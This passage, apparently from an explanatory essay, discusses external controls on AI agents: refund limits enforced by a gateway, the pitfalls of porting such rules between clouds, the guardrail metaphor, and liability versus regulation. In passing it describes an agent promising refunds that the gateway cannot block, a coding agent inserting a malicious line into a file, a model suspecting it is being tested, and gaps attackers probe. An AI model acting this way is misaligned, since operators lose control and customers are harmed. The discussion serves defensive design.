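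The gateway, the shop's main control, can block a $260 refund, but it can't stop an agent that writes its own emails from promising one. By the tribunal's reasoning, the shop might then owe the customer the money. The split design reduces this risk by using standard replies.

### Moving the refund rule to another cloud

A buyer who switches to another make of car gets a seat belt that has passed the same tests. If the shop moves from AWS to Microsoft's Azure, carrying over its refund rule takes more work, even though the rule contains only a role and an amount.

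| Part of the control | Does it carry over? | Work on the new cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The decision: role "refunds", amount below $200 | Yes | None |
| The rule's text in Cedar | Only if the shop runs the open-source Cedar engine itself | Replace AWS's names for users and tools, or rewrite the rule |
| The refund tool's MCP description | Mostly | Connect it to the new gateway |
| Tokens that name the customer and the agent | The format does | Register the agent again, and have the payment service accept the new issuer |
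| Limits on refunds within a session | Not as a ready-made service | Rebuild the running total |
| The solver's proof | Only for unchanged Cedar rules in a Cedar engine | Test the translated rule |
| Logs | The field names, if the shop used common ones | Set up new storage that the agent can't alter |
| The eight tests of the rules | Yes | Run all of them again |

Rewriting the rule for Azure is risky because the two platforms have opposite defaults. AWS's gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, while Azure API Management normally forwards a request unless a policy stops it. If a developer translates the rule literally as "forward refunds below $200", a $250 refund will also go through. She has to write the rule as a refusal instead, blocking any refund that is $200 or more, is requested without the right role, or has no valid amount. The amount must be checked because some software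 treats a missing number as zero, which is below the limit.

The content filter could cause a similar mistake if the shop moves to Google, where "HIGH" is the least strict setting. In both cases the old configuration's wording is misleading, but the tests would reveal the mistake. The $200 test should end with a request for approval on any cloud, so a common standard could begin with the tests and let each provider choose its own rule language.

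The shop can also reduce the work by putting its most important limits in the payment service. The daily cap and per-order limit would then stay in place when the shop changed clouds, as long as the payment service didn't move too. The shop would still need the gateway, since the payment service can't control what the agent reads or whom it emails.

### Is "guardrail" the wrong word?

An opinion article in Fair Observer argues that people shouldn't talk about guardrails for AI at all. A guardrail on a coastal road works because it and the car are both solid, so it stops the car on contact and has no effect before then. The author, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, compares a model to water, which flows around obstacles. In his view, any rules added to a model will either fail or make the model useless.

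He is largely right about rules inside the model, such as prompt instructions, but he doesn't consider controls outside it. A gateway with a $200 refund limit has no effect on a $150 refund and stops a $250 one, which is very close to how his guardrail works. Garman used the same comparison with water to argue for boundaries without gaps.

The guardrail metaphor is also misleading because attackers look for gaps, which drivers don't usually do. A road guardrail protects one dangerous bend, but an agent may have thirty connections, and an attacker needs only one that is unprotected. A company that has installed "guardrails" should therefore be able to list the connections they cover. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient", apparently referring to controls inside the model, since its remedy includes access decisions that don't depend on the model.

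### Engineering or law

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, considers AI safety an engineering problem. At a conference in September 2026, he called for careful engineering and said that a company shouldn't release a product it isn't confident in, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). He also said that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), a Hungarian report, adds that he sees no need for a new body of law for AI and expects existing law and market pressure to restrain companies.

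Much of the evidence about agents supports the first part of his view. A law against undeserved refunds wouldn't stop the refund agent from paying them, but a gateway can stop at least the large ones. Capuano likewise says that companies needn't wait for the federal government, because separate identities, closed networks and action logs are familiar techniques.

There is also market pressure. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reports two analysts' view that many companies keep their agents in pilot projects because they don't trust them yet. The analysts' employer was a paid media partner of the AWS event they were discussing, but this distrust would explain why AWS advertises provable limits.

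Huang's rule about confidence is weaker, because confidence can be misplaced. OpenAI was presumably confident in the isolation of its agents before they reached Hugging Face, and the shop's manager might be confident after 300 clean tickets, which prove little. The rule needs a test chosen by someone other than the seller. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't refute Huang's argument, as Origo points out, but it is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

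Some critics think better controls leave the main problem unsolved. The Free Press Journal wrote of Nvidia's safety platform that "containment is not alignment", meaning that restricting a model doesn't align its goals with the operator's. A coding agent can still insert a malicious line into a file it has permission to edit, and the shop still depends on the model's judgement when the refund agent makes payments below $200.

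However, this is a weak objection to a standard for containment. Testers can check in minutes whether a gateway refuses a $250 request. They have no comparable test for a model's goals, and Astra's frequent suspicion that it was being tested shows how hard one would be to design. A standard can start with containment as long as nobody presents a pass as proof that the model is trustworthy.

Other critics want legally binding rules. Arthur Goldstuck of the research company World Wide Worx compares AI companies that police themselves to a wolf guarding a henhouse, and ITWeb quotes him as saying that only serious consequences such as jail will work. In the same article, Mark Walker of the consultancy T4i says voluntary safeguards are hard to agree on because companies and countries are racing one another, and whoever accepts a burdensome control first may fall behind. A binding rule removes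 that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not between countries.

Lawmakers could rely on liability instead of a design standard. The blogger decadeseven points out that carmakers don't pay for every crash, but may have to pay when they could have foreseen a harm and prevented it with a reasonable design. The threat of claims encourages them to test and repair their cars, and insurers ask how they manage their risks. In California, defendants already can't defend themselves simply by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would allow product liability claims over AI systems.

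Liability suits the part of the problem that a standard can't cover. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether $200 is the right limit, because a shop that chooses a bad limit bears the cost. But courts act after the harm, and a customer whose address has leaked may never learn that an agent disclosed it. She could sue only if there was a log, which a law can require in advance.

The history of seat belts doesn't fully support either side. Cars had belts for years while most people left them unbuckled, so good engineering wasn't enough. The law backed the ignition interlock, but Congress withdrew it within about a year because it was badly made and people hated it. More recently, NHTSA found that dashboard reminders worked better in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

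The best candidates for legal requirements on agents are therefore controls that already have a clear test and cause little annoyance, such as a separate identity, no access by default, a log the agent can't alter and reports of serious incidents. Requiring a person to approve every action would annoy users, as the seat belt interlock annoyed drivers. Requiring agents to resist all prompt injections would be premature, because nobody has yet agreed how to test for that.
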